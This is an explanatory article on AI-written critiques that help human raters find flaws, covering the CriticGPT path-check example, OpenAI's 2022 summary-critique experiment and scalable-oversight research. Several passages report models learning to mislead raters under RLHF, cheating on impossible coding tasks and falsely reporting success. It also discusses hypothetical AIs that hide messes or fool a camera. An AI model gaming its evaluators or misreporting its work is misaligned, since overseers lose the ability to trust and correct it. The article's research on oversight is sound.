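# AI-written critiques as an aid to human evaluation of AI outputs

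## Why human ratings fail on hard outputs, and what a critique adds

An AI-written critique is a short text in which a language model tells a human rater what is wrong with a particular piece of AI output, such as a false sentence in a summary or a bug in a program. AI developers depend on human ratings because the standard way to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant is to train it towards answers that people rate highly. But raters have limited time, and they miss flaws in work that is long, technical or written to look good. A critic, which is a model trained or prompted to write critiques, helps by letting raters check a flaw the critique points out instead of searching the whole answer for one.

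Consider a request for a short Python function that opens a file for a user but refuses any file outside a folder named "/safedir". Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, set this exercise and a handful of others to 47 programmers, choosing mistakes that introductory security courses commonly teach. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. A team at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, later put the same question to ChatGPT. With shorter names and without its comments, the heart of the answer was this:

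```
full = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise an error
```

The first line turns whatever the user typed into a full address, which defeats the old trick of climbing out of a folder with "..". The second compares the opening characters of that address with "/safedir". It looks careful, and on the tests most people would think of, it works:

| Path the user asks for | Full address | Does the function allow it? | Is it really inside? |
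|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | /safedir/notes.txt | yes | yes |
| /etc/passwd | /etc/passwd | no | no |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | /etc/passwd | no | no |
| /safedir_old/keys.txt | /safedir_old/keys.txt | yes | no |

The last row is the bug. "/safedir_old" is a different folder, but its name begins with the same eight characters.

### How a missed flaw becomes a rewarded one

Suppose a rater is shown this function during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people first rate outputs or pick the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

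Nothing in this loop measures whether the function is safe. If the rater approves it, the reward model learns to score such code highly, and training leads the model to write more of it. An occasional miss does little harm because the reward model learns from many ratings and other raters will catch the flaw, but misses that raters share do not average out.

The flawed version can even score higher. Suppose raters approve the short function nine times in ten, because few of them think of the similar folder name, but approve a correct version only eight times in ten, because it is longer and harder to follow. Training on these ratings would then favor the bug. These numbers are invented, but the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which raters who cannot fully understand a correct answer may mark it down.

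OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) had already named the risk that models would learn to produce work that looks good and contains errors people consistently overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for it. They distinguish three rewards:

- R*, whether the answer is in fact correct
- R^human, the verdict of a person with limited time
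- R^train, the cheap automatic stand-in for that verdict, which training actually maximises

Training pushes up R^train. R^human may rise with it, because the stand-in copies human weaknesses, while R* stays where it was.

In two models that were small even for their time, RLHF raised human approval of the outputs but barely changed their correctness. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. After RLHF, their approval rose by 14.3 percentage points for programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points for reading answers, depending on the reward model. Their error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Some of the programs written after RLHF passed every test the raters wrote but were still partly wrong.

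In the programming task, the experimenters built part of the blind spot into the reward themselves. They had too few human ratings of code to train a reward model, so they gave full reward to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This rule imitates human raters fairly well. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the rule agreed with human verdicts nearly as well as one human agreed with another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The reading task is cleaner evidence, since its reward models learned from real human judgements and the same pattern appeared.

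Newer models are far more capable, and the concern has moved to harder work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that training on human approval concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Those figures do not show that human ratings taught the behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues add that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, but they worry about tasks where such errors would be harder to catch.

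### Scalable oversight

The general problem is called scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term for a narrower problem, a shortage of human time. Its example is a cleaning robot whose reward would ideally reflect how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office. For each training example, though, the user has time for only a quick look for visible dirt, and a robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under the rug. In this version of the problem, the user could judge the work well if given the hours.

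By 2022, the emphasis had shifted to tasks that people find hard to evaluate at all, as in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both difficulties, the cost of frequent checking and the complexity of the work being checked. Today the term usually covers methods that let people give correct feedback on AI work too hard for them to judge unaided, including work by models more capable than their supervisors. The "/safedir" function falls somewhere between the two senses. Most programmers could find the bug with enough time and suspicion, but they would see nothing in the code that suggests looking there.

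### Checking a flaw against finding one

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that writes critiques, on the function. It commented that the startswith test is insecure and that "users could exploit this with symlinks or by naming directories similarly." A reader who would never have thought of the problem with similar names can confirm it in under a minute by imagining a folder called "/safedir_old" and comparing its first eight characters with "/safedir".

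The remark about symlinks takes more knowledge to check. A symlink is an entry in a folder that redirects to another place on the machine. The function doesn't follow these redirections before it compares paths, so a link inside "/safedir" can lead anywhere. The comment is right about this too, but the first fix it suggests, a Python function that compares the two paths folder by folder, solves only the problem of similar names. A link would still get through. Even in a textbook case, then, some claims in a critique are much easier to check than others.

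*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) assumes that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Using critiques relies on a similar assumption, that judging the critique is easier than judging the answer. For code, there is a logical reason to expect this. "The function never opens a file outside /safedir" is a claim about every possible path, and no rater can try them all, but a single path that breaks the rule refutes it. In symbols, an answer x is acceptable if ∀y φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) means that x survives objection y. The rater only has to check φ(x, y) for the one objection y that the critic supplies.

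*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a critic's objection a witness when a person can verify it from a local excerpt of the answer. Examples include a failing test and a counterexample to a step in a fifty-page proof. A verified witness shows that the answer is wrong, but the absence of one shows only that the answer survived these particular critics within a given amount of checking. If CriticGPT had mentioned only symlinks, for example, the rater would have learned nothing about "/safedir_old".

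Some direct evidence suggests that people find it easier to judge critiques of answers than to judge the answers themselves. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had 32 graduates either answer exam questions, judge two other people's answers, or judge two critiques of those answers. In school mathematics, accuracy was 66% for answering, 83% for judging answers and 91% for judging critiques. Across the three tasks, time per question stayed at about 15 minutes in mathematics but fell from 18 minutes to 10 in Chinese reading.

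Some of that gain comes from extra labour, since the later judges see everything that earlier participants wrote. When the team compared each stage with a majority vote that used the same total effort, the advantage shrank. On civil-service exam questions, the majority vote scored 83.6% and judging critiques scored 85.9%. In another test, on harder mathematics, the language model Qwen2.5-72B wrote the answers and critiques. People got 44% right working alone, 69% when judging the model's answers, and 70% when judging its critiques, so almost all of the help came from seeing the answers. These results support the assumption only weakly, and only for exam questions with a fixed set of options.

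### When checking is no easier

McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines, which they warn may be hard to localise or explain. If the path check handled names correctly but a different part of the program let users create links inside "/safedir", each part might pass review by itself. A critique would have to describe how the two parts interact, and a rater would have to understand both to confirm it, which is close to reviewing the program unaided.

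A body of research can fail in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a new model is safe. If all ten depend on the same assumption, together they provide much less assurance than a reader who treats them as independent would think, even if no paper contains an error that a critic could quote.

Other questions lead only to further questions that are just as hard. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change. Evaluating an answer may require settling complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on climate predictions. Splitting the problem up still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues regard it as an open question how far this holds for AI safety research, where some parts are judgement calls on which experts disagree.

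Leike and colleagues point out that a very short answer, such as a bare "yes", can be as hard to check as the question is to answer, although asking for an explanation as well usually makes checking easier than answering. On matters of taste, every answer may be open to valid criticism because raters want different things.

### The proposals of 2018

The idea of using AI to help people evaluate AI goes back to three papers that appeared between May and November 2018.

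*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two models argue against each other before a human judge. Its argument starts with a system that could both give answers and critique them. A critique may itself be wrong in a way that a person would miss, so the objections continue until the person can decide.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results. The model then trains to reproduce the combined answer by itself, which makes it a better helper in the next round. The experiments used a hand-written program in place of the person on five toy problems, so they did not test whether people can split up real problems this way.

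Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which developers first train assistants on narrow evaluation tasks that people can judge, such as checking whether a research paper reports its experiments accurately. The assistants then help people evaluate a more capable model on the harder task of writing the paper, and the process repeats. Leike and colleagues could not say whether small errors in one round would grow into larger ones in the next. McAleese and colleagues describe critiques as only the first step of this scheme and say they do not know when a further step would be appropriate.

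### Critiques that no person reads

A model can also criticise its own answer and revise it with no person involved, which researchers call self-correction. If self-correction succeeds on the "/safedir" function, the result is a safer function. Showing a critique to a rater instead leaves the function unchanged but leads the rater to give it the low rating it deserves, and the reward model can learn from that rating.

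Early results on self-correction were mixed. Saunders and colleagues found that large models could use their own critiques to improve their summaries, but small models could not. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to fix their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, report better results with more recent models, with gains that depend on how easy the answers are to check. On logic puzzles where a model can test a proposed solution line by line, a second pass removed about 66% of errors on average and turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and spoiled 13.25%. A rater who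 saw only the revised answers, without a critique, would have no new help in telling the corrected answers from the spoiled ones.

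## The 2022 experiment with critiques of summaries

In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI published the first substantial test of whether a language model's critiques help people judge its outputs. The base task was topic-based summarisation, which involves reading a passage, such as a short story or a Wikipedia article, and answering a request about one aspect of it, usually in a few sentences.

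One task was to summarise the setting of a short story titled "The King". The model answered that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom, and described the king as good and active and the narrator as a child puzzled by how different the king is from other people. The same model then criticised its answer: "The story is set in a kingdom in Minecraft." The summary had left out the most distinctive thing about the setting, which is that it is in a video game. A rater who read only the summary would see nothing wrong with it, but the critique gives the rater one fact to check in the passage.

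### One model trained on five tasks

The team collected its training data from paid contractors in three rounds. In the first, contractors read passages, wrote questions about them and answered the questions. In the second, they saw several model-written answers to each question, rated each answer from 1 to 7 and listed its flaws, roughly in order of importance. Each critique had to make a single, specific point. Contractors rated its severity as minor, medium, major or critical, with each level meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. For part of the data, they rewrote the answer to fix each flaw. In the third round, they saw between 8 and 16 model-written critiques of an answer and marked the helpful ones.

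Saunders and colleagues then trained a single model to imitate what the contractors had done in all three rounds:

| Task | What the model learned to produce | Training examples from topic-based summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | a summary on the requested topic | 6,235 |
| Detect flaws | yes or no: would a person criticise this answer? | 31,279 |
| Critique | a statement of one flaw | 15,277 |
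| Judge critiques | yes or no: would a person find this critique helpful? | 41,724 |
| Revise | a better answer, with or without a critique to work from | 14,323 |

The labels for detecting flaws took no extra work, because an answer counted as flawless if the contractor had listed no flaws in it. In the training text, a critique always followed a "Yes" to the question of whether the answer had flaws. The model therefore learned to write critiques only from examples where someone had found a flaw, so it would probably criticize even a perfect summary if asked.

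The filter for bad critiques was the helpfulness score, the model's own estimate of how likely a person was to find a critique helpful. In one published sample, the score separated correct critiques from incorrect ones, though all of them were about a spelling mistake. The model had summarised a passage about Mike Pompeo's views on human rights and had written "principals" where it meant "principles". Of its five distinct critiques, three gave the correct spelling and scored between 0.58 and 0.73. The other two proposed adding an "l" or an "a" and scored 0.13 and 0.15.

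Raters found this model's critiques helpful more often than critiques from models trained in the style of InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model. Critiques written by people were still substantially better.

### What raters found with help

In the main test, raters read a summary and wrote as many different criticisms of it as they could, with no time limit. The team chose long passages, of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words), because it expected help to matter more on longer texts.

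Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote both an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be serious but hard to spot. Raters judged each kind of summary with or without help, and a different rater took each of the six conditions. Raters with help saw eight critiques from the model, minus any duplicates, sorted by helpfulness score, along with the scores themselves. They could click a critique to copy it into their own list and edit it there.

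| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries that raters criticised | 54% | 78% |
| Mean rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that raters found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms judged valid by the author of the misleading summary | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

OpenAI reported that raters who were shown AI-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in model-written summaries than raters without them. They took slightly longer, but only because they wrote more criticisms, and each extra criticism was associated with about one extra minute. An earlier trial varied the number of critiques shown. Raters wrote 0.74 criticisms per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and the average time stayed close to six minutes in all three cases.

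Most of the criticisms that assisted raters submitted came from the model, and raters edited only 15.3% of those. They took about as many from the model as unassisted raters found by themselves. Assisted raters submitted only about 50% more criticisms in total, so they must have written fewer of their own, perhaps half as many as unassisted raters. Some of the model's critiques therefore replaced criticisms that raters would have written anyway.

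Minor criticisms increased most, although major and critical ones increased too, and complaints about missing information rose more than complaints about false statements. One summary explained asynchronous programming, a way for a program to make progress on several tasks at once. The rater without help gave it 7 out of 7 and no criticisms. The rater with help gave it 5 and three criticisms. One of these, which came from the model, was that the summary left out the scheduler's name, "event loop". That criticism is correct, but it is hard to say whether 5 is a better rating than 7. It is also unclear whether the mean rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 because raters judged the summaries better or because they had a longer list of complaints.

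### Why some summaries were wrong on purpose

Raters reported more flaws and gave lower ratings, but they would have done the same if the critiques had only sounded convincing, because they would have copied them. On an ordinary summary, a misleading critique of good work produces the same data as a sound critique of poor work. Telling the two apart requires someone who knows what is wrong with the summary, such as the person who planted a flaw in it.

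In one pair of summaries, the honest version stated that Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences by "the police service and ministry staff". The misleading version replaced the police service with judges. The rater without help complained about two omissions but missed the change, while the rater with help caught it using a critique that the model had scored at 0.57. Both raters still gave the misleading summary 5 out of 7.

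A rater who accepted every critique would also find more of the planted flaws, so the people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each of the other criticisms was valid. They accepted about the same share from raters with help (71%) as from raters without it (73%). But raters with help wrote more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose along with the valid ones, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per misleading summary, going by the published figures. Only one person judged each criticism, and that person may have been reluctant to accept complaints about the parts of the summary that were meant to be right.

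The planted flaws are the best evidence in the experiment. People found 27% of them without critiques and 45% with critiques, a gain well outside the margin of error of about five points on each figure. But they still missed more than half of the planted flaws, even with eight critiques and as much time as they wanted.

Jan Leike, a co-author of the experiment, later recommended planted flaws as a general way to measure progress. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike explained that a good test of assistance needs real tasks that people cannot easily judge alone and a known right answer. Real tasks this hard rarely come with one. Adding a flaw to a real answer solves this problem because the researchers know which version contains the flaw. A randomised trial can then show people either the original or the flawed version, with or without assistance.

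Leike and his audience discussed several weaknesses of the method. People often plant flaws that are not very hard to find. An AI system could plant subtler ones, but an AI assistant might then recognise signs of tampering without understanding what is wrong. It would score well, but for a skill that doesn't help with natural errors. Leike also described the measured effect as still rather subtle.

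### Larger models were harder to fault and better at finding fault

A model might not be able to criticise its own work, since a model that could recognise a flaw might have avoided it. However, recognising an error is often easier than avoiding one. Making the model larger does not settle the question, because a larger model should be a better critic but should also leave subtler flaws.

Saunders and colleagues trained models of several sizes and asked raters to judge each model's critiques of its own summaries. Raters could find nothing to criticise in more than 30% of the strongest models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. But the critiques improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticise. Raters found larger models' self-critiques helpful more often, even when the count included summaries in which the raters themselves had found no flaw. The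 team also paired critics of each size with summaries from models of each size, and again the larger models wrote better critiques and produced summaries that were harder to criticise.

This result was encouraging for scalable oversight because it suggests that AI help could keep pace with the work it is meant to check. The training data held more critiques of larger models' answers, which could have favoured larger models, though Saunders and colleagues thought the effect was small. The results were also less clear on synthetic tasks in which a program could check every critique. In one, the model put words in alphabetical order, and a valid critique had to name a missing or extra word, or two adjacent words in the wrong order. In another, it assigned true or false to a set of variables, and a valid critique had to name a logical condition that the assignment broke. Saunders and colleagues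 wrote that they had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and that reinforcement learning might change it. They also found that models could detect some flaws in their answers that they failed to state.

Later work supports the first half of the result more firmly than the second. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, and then judge one another's solutions as correct or incorrect. Errors by stronger models were clearly harder to detect. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better judges too, but their advantage was steady on problems of medium difficulty and mostly vanished on easy ones. GPT-4o was sometimes little more useful as a judge than a much smaller model, for example when the solutions came from strong models. The models gave only verdicts, and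 no person read a critique, so the study is only indirect evidence about the 2022 result.

### Using critiques to revise the summaries

The team also tested the quality of the critiques by checking whether the model could use them to improve summaries. If a critique identifies a real flaw, a revision based on it should be better than one made without it.

For the story set in Minecraft, the model produced three revisions. For the first, it used the critique quoted earlier and changed "medieval kingdom" to "kingdom in Minecraft". For the second, it wrote eight critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score, a request to mention that the setting is a video game. The resulting revision described a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft. For the third, it tried to improve the answer without a critique and added the sentence "The setting is in a video game" at the end. A rater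 preferred all three to the original, which was a condition for inclusion in the published samples. None of the three removed the remarks about the king's character and the narrator's curiosity, which are irrelevant to the setting.

Overall, large models improved their summaries by revising them, but small models did not. The team normally let a model keep its original answer if the model predicted that a revision would draw more criticism. Without that option, small models were exceptionally bad at revising from critiques. Even the largest model's gain was moderate. Its best revisions beat the original in around 60% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement.

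The critiques accounted for only part of the improvement. Revisions based on a critique beat revisions made without one only when the model had first chosen the best of several critiques, and the results were noisy. Choosing among critiques also takes computation. Using roughly the same amount to write eight new summaries and keep the one least likely to attract criticism worked about as well. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best appeared to work even better.

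Later research supports this caveat for small models. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested seven ways of improving answers to mathematics questions on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The study compared each method with answering the question repeatedly and keeping the most common answer, using the same amount of generated text. In all 18 comparisons where a model inspected its own work, it did worse than with this simpler method, although not every gap was statistically reliable. With the largest model, methods that rewrote the answer scored 3.6 to 10.1 percentage points lower.

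Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, report the opposite for models of similar size, but they matched the number of starting attempts, not the amount of computation. Their method takes eight attempts through four rounds of continuing, criticising and correcting, which requires 104 calls to the model, compared with eight for a plain majority vote. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, the smallest model's accuracy was 29.4% with the vote and 58.0% with the full method. Accuracy was still 55.6% when they removed the critiques and kept the rewriting, so most of the benefit came from rewriting the answer, as in 2022.

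Larger models seem to get more out of revision. In *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026), independent attempts worked better than repeated self-revision for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but worse for GPT-5.4. The task was *autoformalization*, which means translating ordinary mathematics into a language that a computer can check. The results fit the 2022 finding that models need to be large to benefit from revision.

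*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to rate the proof correct, even when a separate checking model easily found flaws. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for good proofs and for accurate assessments of them, including whether the flaws it reported were real. After this training, its proofs of hard competition problems improved substantially with more rounds of revision, up to a limit of eight attempts. The team's own checking model scored these proofs, but human experts separately confirmed the best proofs from a larger search, in which the model completely solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

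*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) trains critics on summaries and other tasks, rewarding each critique according to how the revised answer compares with the original. This way, nobody has to judge the critique itself. But a critique that helps a model write a better answer may not be one that a person can check, and assisted rating depends on critiques that people can check.

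### An easy task without an answer key

Apart from the planted flaws, the summary experiment relied entirely on the judgment of the raters, which it was meant to improve, because there was no independent record of what was wrong with the model's own summaries. Raters could also make mistakes. One rater saw a summary in which soldiers take away a girl's mother instead of her father, recorded the error as critical, and then rated the summary 7 out of 7.

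The experiment gives little support to the assumption that critiques are easier to judge than answers. When two people compared a pair of critiques, they agreed about which was more helpful roughly 75% of the time, about as often as when they compared a pair of answers. Two people can accept that a critique is correct but disagree about whether it matters, so these figures don't directly measure agreement about truth. Still, if critiques were much easier to judge, one would expect people to agree about them more often than about answers.

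Summaries were also easy to evaluate without help, taking only about ten minutes by OpenAI's estimate. Critiques could help more on harder tasks, where evaluators have more room to improve. They could also stop helping, because they would be harder to write and check.

The team had first tried using critiques to help raters choose between two answers, as raters often do in RLHF. It tested whether critiques brought a single rater's choices closer to the combined judgement of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people did. Critiques written by the model made comparisons faster, but the gain in accuracy was so small that it could have been noise. The team dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling, and no one went on to train a summariser on assisted ratings. The published result therefore shows that people find more flaws with help, but not that the help produces better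 ratings or better models.

The model was also limited by how it was trained. It learned by imitating critiques from the same pool of contractors who later used its help, so it was unlikely to produce a criticism that none of them would have written. In effect, its critiques gave each rater the points that a more careful colleague might have noticed. This helps when raters make mistakes out of haste or boredom, as many probably did here, but it helps much less with flaws that all the raters miss, which are the ones RLHF ends up rewarding. Later critics, including CriticGPT, used reinforcement learning to go beyond imitation.

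Two months after the experiment, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) presented it as part of the company's main plan for supervising more capable systems. The plan was based on recursive reward modelling. The document warned that using AI to help with evaluation could amplify even subtle biases or weaknesses in the AI assistant. It also announced a set of coding tasks, chosen because people would find them very difficult to evaluate reliably without help.

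## Flaws a model can detect but does not state

Raters in the 2022 experiment missed more than half of the planted flaws, even with eight critiques to read. The model may have failed to detect those flaws, in which case only a better model would help. Or it may have detected some of them but written critiques about something else, so the information never reached the rater. Saunders and colleagues designed a comparison to distinguish these possibilities. They used a single model to write the summaries, judge whether they had flaws and write the critiques, so if it could recognise a mistake in one role, it should have been able to use that knowledge in the others.

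### Generation, discrimination and critique on one scale

The team compared three abilities by measuring how good an answer each one leads to:

- G, for generation, is the average quality of a single answer.
- D, for discrimination, is the quality that results when the model writes N answers and its own discriminator picks the one least likely to have a flaw.
- C, for critique, is the quality that results when the model writes N answers and a critique of each, and a person picks the answer whose critique is least damaging. An invalid critique does no damage, and a valid one does more damage the more severe the flaw.

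The main results use N = 2. Under plain accuracy, a discriminator can score well by recognising hard questions without detecting anything wrong in a particular answer. Choosing between answers to the same question avoids this problem.

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are good and that its discriminator is perfect. Its critiques expose half of the bad answers and never lead a person to reject a good one. When a critique exposes nothing, the person tosses a coin to decide whether the answer is good.

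| The two answers | Share of questions | Good picks at random (G) | Good picks by discriminator (D) | Good picks by critique (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| One good, one bad | 48% | 24% | 48% | 36% |
| Both bad | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 60% | 84% | 72% |

Only the middle row differs. In half of those pairs, a critique exposes the bad answer, which gives 24 points. In the other half, a coin flip is right half the time, which gives another 12. The 12-point gap between D and C measures the information that shows up in the model's verdicts but not in its critiques.

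Summaries have no answer key, so raters compared the selected summary with one of the sampled summaries. Even perfect selection cannot win every comparison. If the opponent is a random one of the N answers, it has a 1/N chance of being the selected answer itself, which counts as half a win. The best possible win rate is therefore 1 − 1/(2N), which is 75% for two answers. When answers are simply right or wrong, many pairs tie and the best possible win rate is lower. The win rate is then (1 + accuracy after selection − accuracy before) / 2, so the accuracies of 84% and 72% in the example become win rates of 62% and 56%.

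### What the gaps mean for oversight

If D exceeds G, the model can tell when its own answers are poor, and developers can improve its output by letting it choose the best ones. If C exceeds G, people can choose with the help of its critiques. If C is below G, the model could write some good answers without being able to explain what is wrong with worse ones, and raters who depended on its critiques would have no reason to mark the worse ones down.

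A more ambitious goal is to close the gap between D and C, so that whenever the model detects a poor answer, it can give a person a reason to reject it. Saunders and colleagues thought this could be a substantial step towards solving the technical side of alignment, though they called the discussion highly speculative.

Even when a discriminator detects more flaws than the critic describes, dropping the critiques and training on the discriminator's verdicts can leave flaws that human raters don't know about undetected. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. No rater would have marked code down for it, so a discriminator trained on human ratings would not learn to flag it. A critic might still describe it, because a person could confirm the vulnerability once someone pointed it out. A verdict without a critique also gives people little insight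 into how the discriminator will behave on new kinds of work.

### The results in 2022

D and C were both higher than G, except on tasks the models could not do at all. For summaries, D was also higher than C. Larger models wrote better critiques but also got better at detecting flaws, and the gap between D and C stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest.

The program-checked synthetic tasks gave mixed results. D exceeded C on 3-SAT, the task with true-or-false variables. C exceeded D on six-digit addition and on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about a passage. A valid critique on RACE had to name a wrongly answered question and give the right answer. The gap may have shrunk with model size on most of these tasks, but it widened on RACE.

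A critic can beat a discriminator because the person or program that checks the critique helps judge whether the flaw is real. A model that detects only a slight chance of an error in the third digit of a sum can still claim there is one. If the claim is false, the checker rejects it and the answer is not marked down. The discriminator gets no such help. Saunders and colleagues considered this a real advantage of having a person in the loop, but it means that a negative gap does not show that the model has stated every flaw it could detect.

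For summaries, showing the person eight critiques of each answer worked better than showing only the best of the eight, which worked better than showing a single critique. All three seemed to work less well than the discriminator.

Because people judged the summaries, these comparisons miss any flaw that all the raters overlook. The team also tested its largest model on the pairs of honest and misleading summaries, where the right choice was known. The discriminator picked the honest summary more often than a method that sampled several critiques and treated the highest helpfulness score as a sign of a flaw. Sampling more critiques narrowed the gap, but the method's accuracy seemed to level off below the discriminator's. No one read the critiques in this test, and the helpfulness score may have favoured nitpicks over serious flaws.

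### Right verdicts without reasons

Part of the gap between the flaws a model detects and those it states may come from cues that would not make useful critiques. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the discriminator could recognise a contractor's writing style and guess that this contractor's summaries tend to have flaws. The guess might often be right, but a rater would learn nothing about the summary from a critique saying that its writer seems careless.

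Style probably does not explain the whole gap between the flaws a model detects and those it states. The same contractor wrote both summaries in each honest and misleading pair, so recognising the author would not have helped the discriminator, although it could have picked up more general signs of an attempt to mislead. The 3-SAT assignments had no author, and a valid critique only had to name one broken condition, yet the model could often tell that an assignment was wrong without being able to say where.

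More recent models seem to rely less on shortcuts, at least on problems they can work through. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) classifies the written reasoning behind models' verdicts, counting it as a shortcut when the model merely repeats someone's claim or defers to a consensus. Two Qwen3.5 models reached essentially all their correct verdicts through real checking. On programming problems, however, critics sometimes rejected correct code after tracing it incorrectly, and a reviewer who does not run the code could easily believe them. Such critiques also lower C, which depends on people not being misled by criticism of good answers.

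### Flaws that resist words

Saunders and colleagues note that a judgement can be reliable even when nobody can write down the reasons for it. For example, a person can easily tell a cat from a dog but may struggle to explain why a photograph shows a cat. The researchers acknowledge that their approach does not address flaws a model cannot put into words, so the gap between a model's ability to detect flaws (D) and its ability to state them (C) could remain large even after much more work.

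*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates a related problem with a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by operating a complicated vault. For each possible plan, the AI predicts what the security camera will show, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI must somehow represent the tampering, but the video does not show it.

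The obvious remedy is to train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Two very different systems would pass this training:

- A direct translator looks up what the AI has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and says that.

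They give identical answers on the simple cases. When a plan fools the camera, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people make mistakes in the training labels, the simulator even fits the labels better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

The same ambiguity affects critics. Training a critic on criticisms that raters confirm could teach it to report what is wrong with an answer, or to report what a rater would think is wrong with it. A critic that learned the second would leave out flaws that raters would never suspect.

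"The diamond is gone" is easy to say and understand, so the difficulty in this example is connecting the sentence to the right part of the AI's internal workings. The Alignment Research Center, which published the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the worst case, no part of the AI's model corresponds to "diamond" or "robber".

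Christiano and colleagues also considered whether AI help could close the gap. They argued that even if methods such as debate and recursive reward modelling work as intended and teach people as much as possible, training might give an AI knowledge that would be far harder to acquire through explanation. For instance, a system that predicts how proteins fold may be much easier to train than one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. This is a worst-case argument, because they look for any scenario in which a method fails, however unlikely. It probably explains little of the 2022 gap, since most flaws in a short summary are easy to state.

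Some flaws are hard to point to because they are omissions. Marro and colleagues therefore accept what they call an obscurity claim, in which the critic shows that a person cannot check the answer in reasonable time, for example because a major claim has no justification. The critic need not show that the answer is wrong, but must still notice the omission. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), model judges accepted between 78% and 99% of worked solutions from which the experimenters had deleted a required step. This is partly defensible, because the judges were asked whether the answer followed, and a reader could sometimes infer the missing step. Still, the largest judge flagged 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact and only 4.7% of those with a missing step.

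### Training that rewards the verdict

A model may also fail to state a flaw because nothing in its training rewarded it for doing so. Verdicts are much easier to score than reasons. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), which trains a model to criticise its reasoning as it goes, can check directly whether the model judged its final answer correctly, but no human labels exist for the individual steps. Rewarding only final verdicts would improve the model's ability to judge answers (D) without directly training its ability to state flaws (C).

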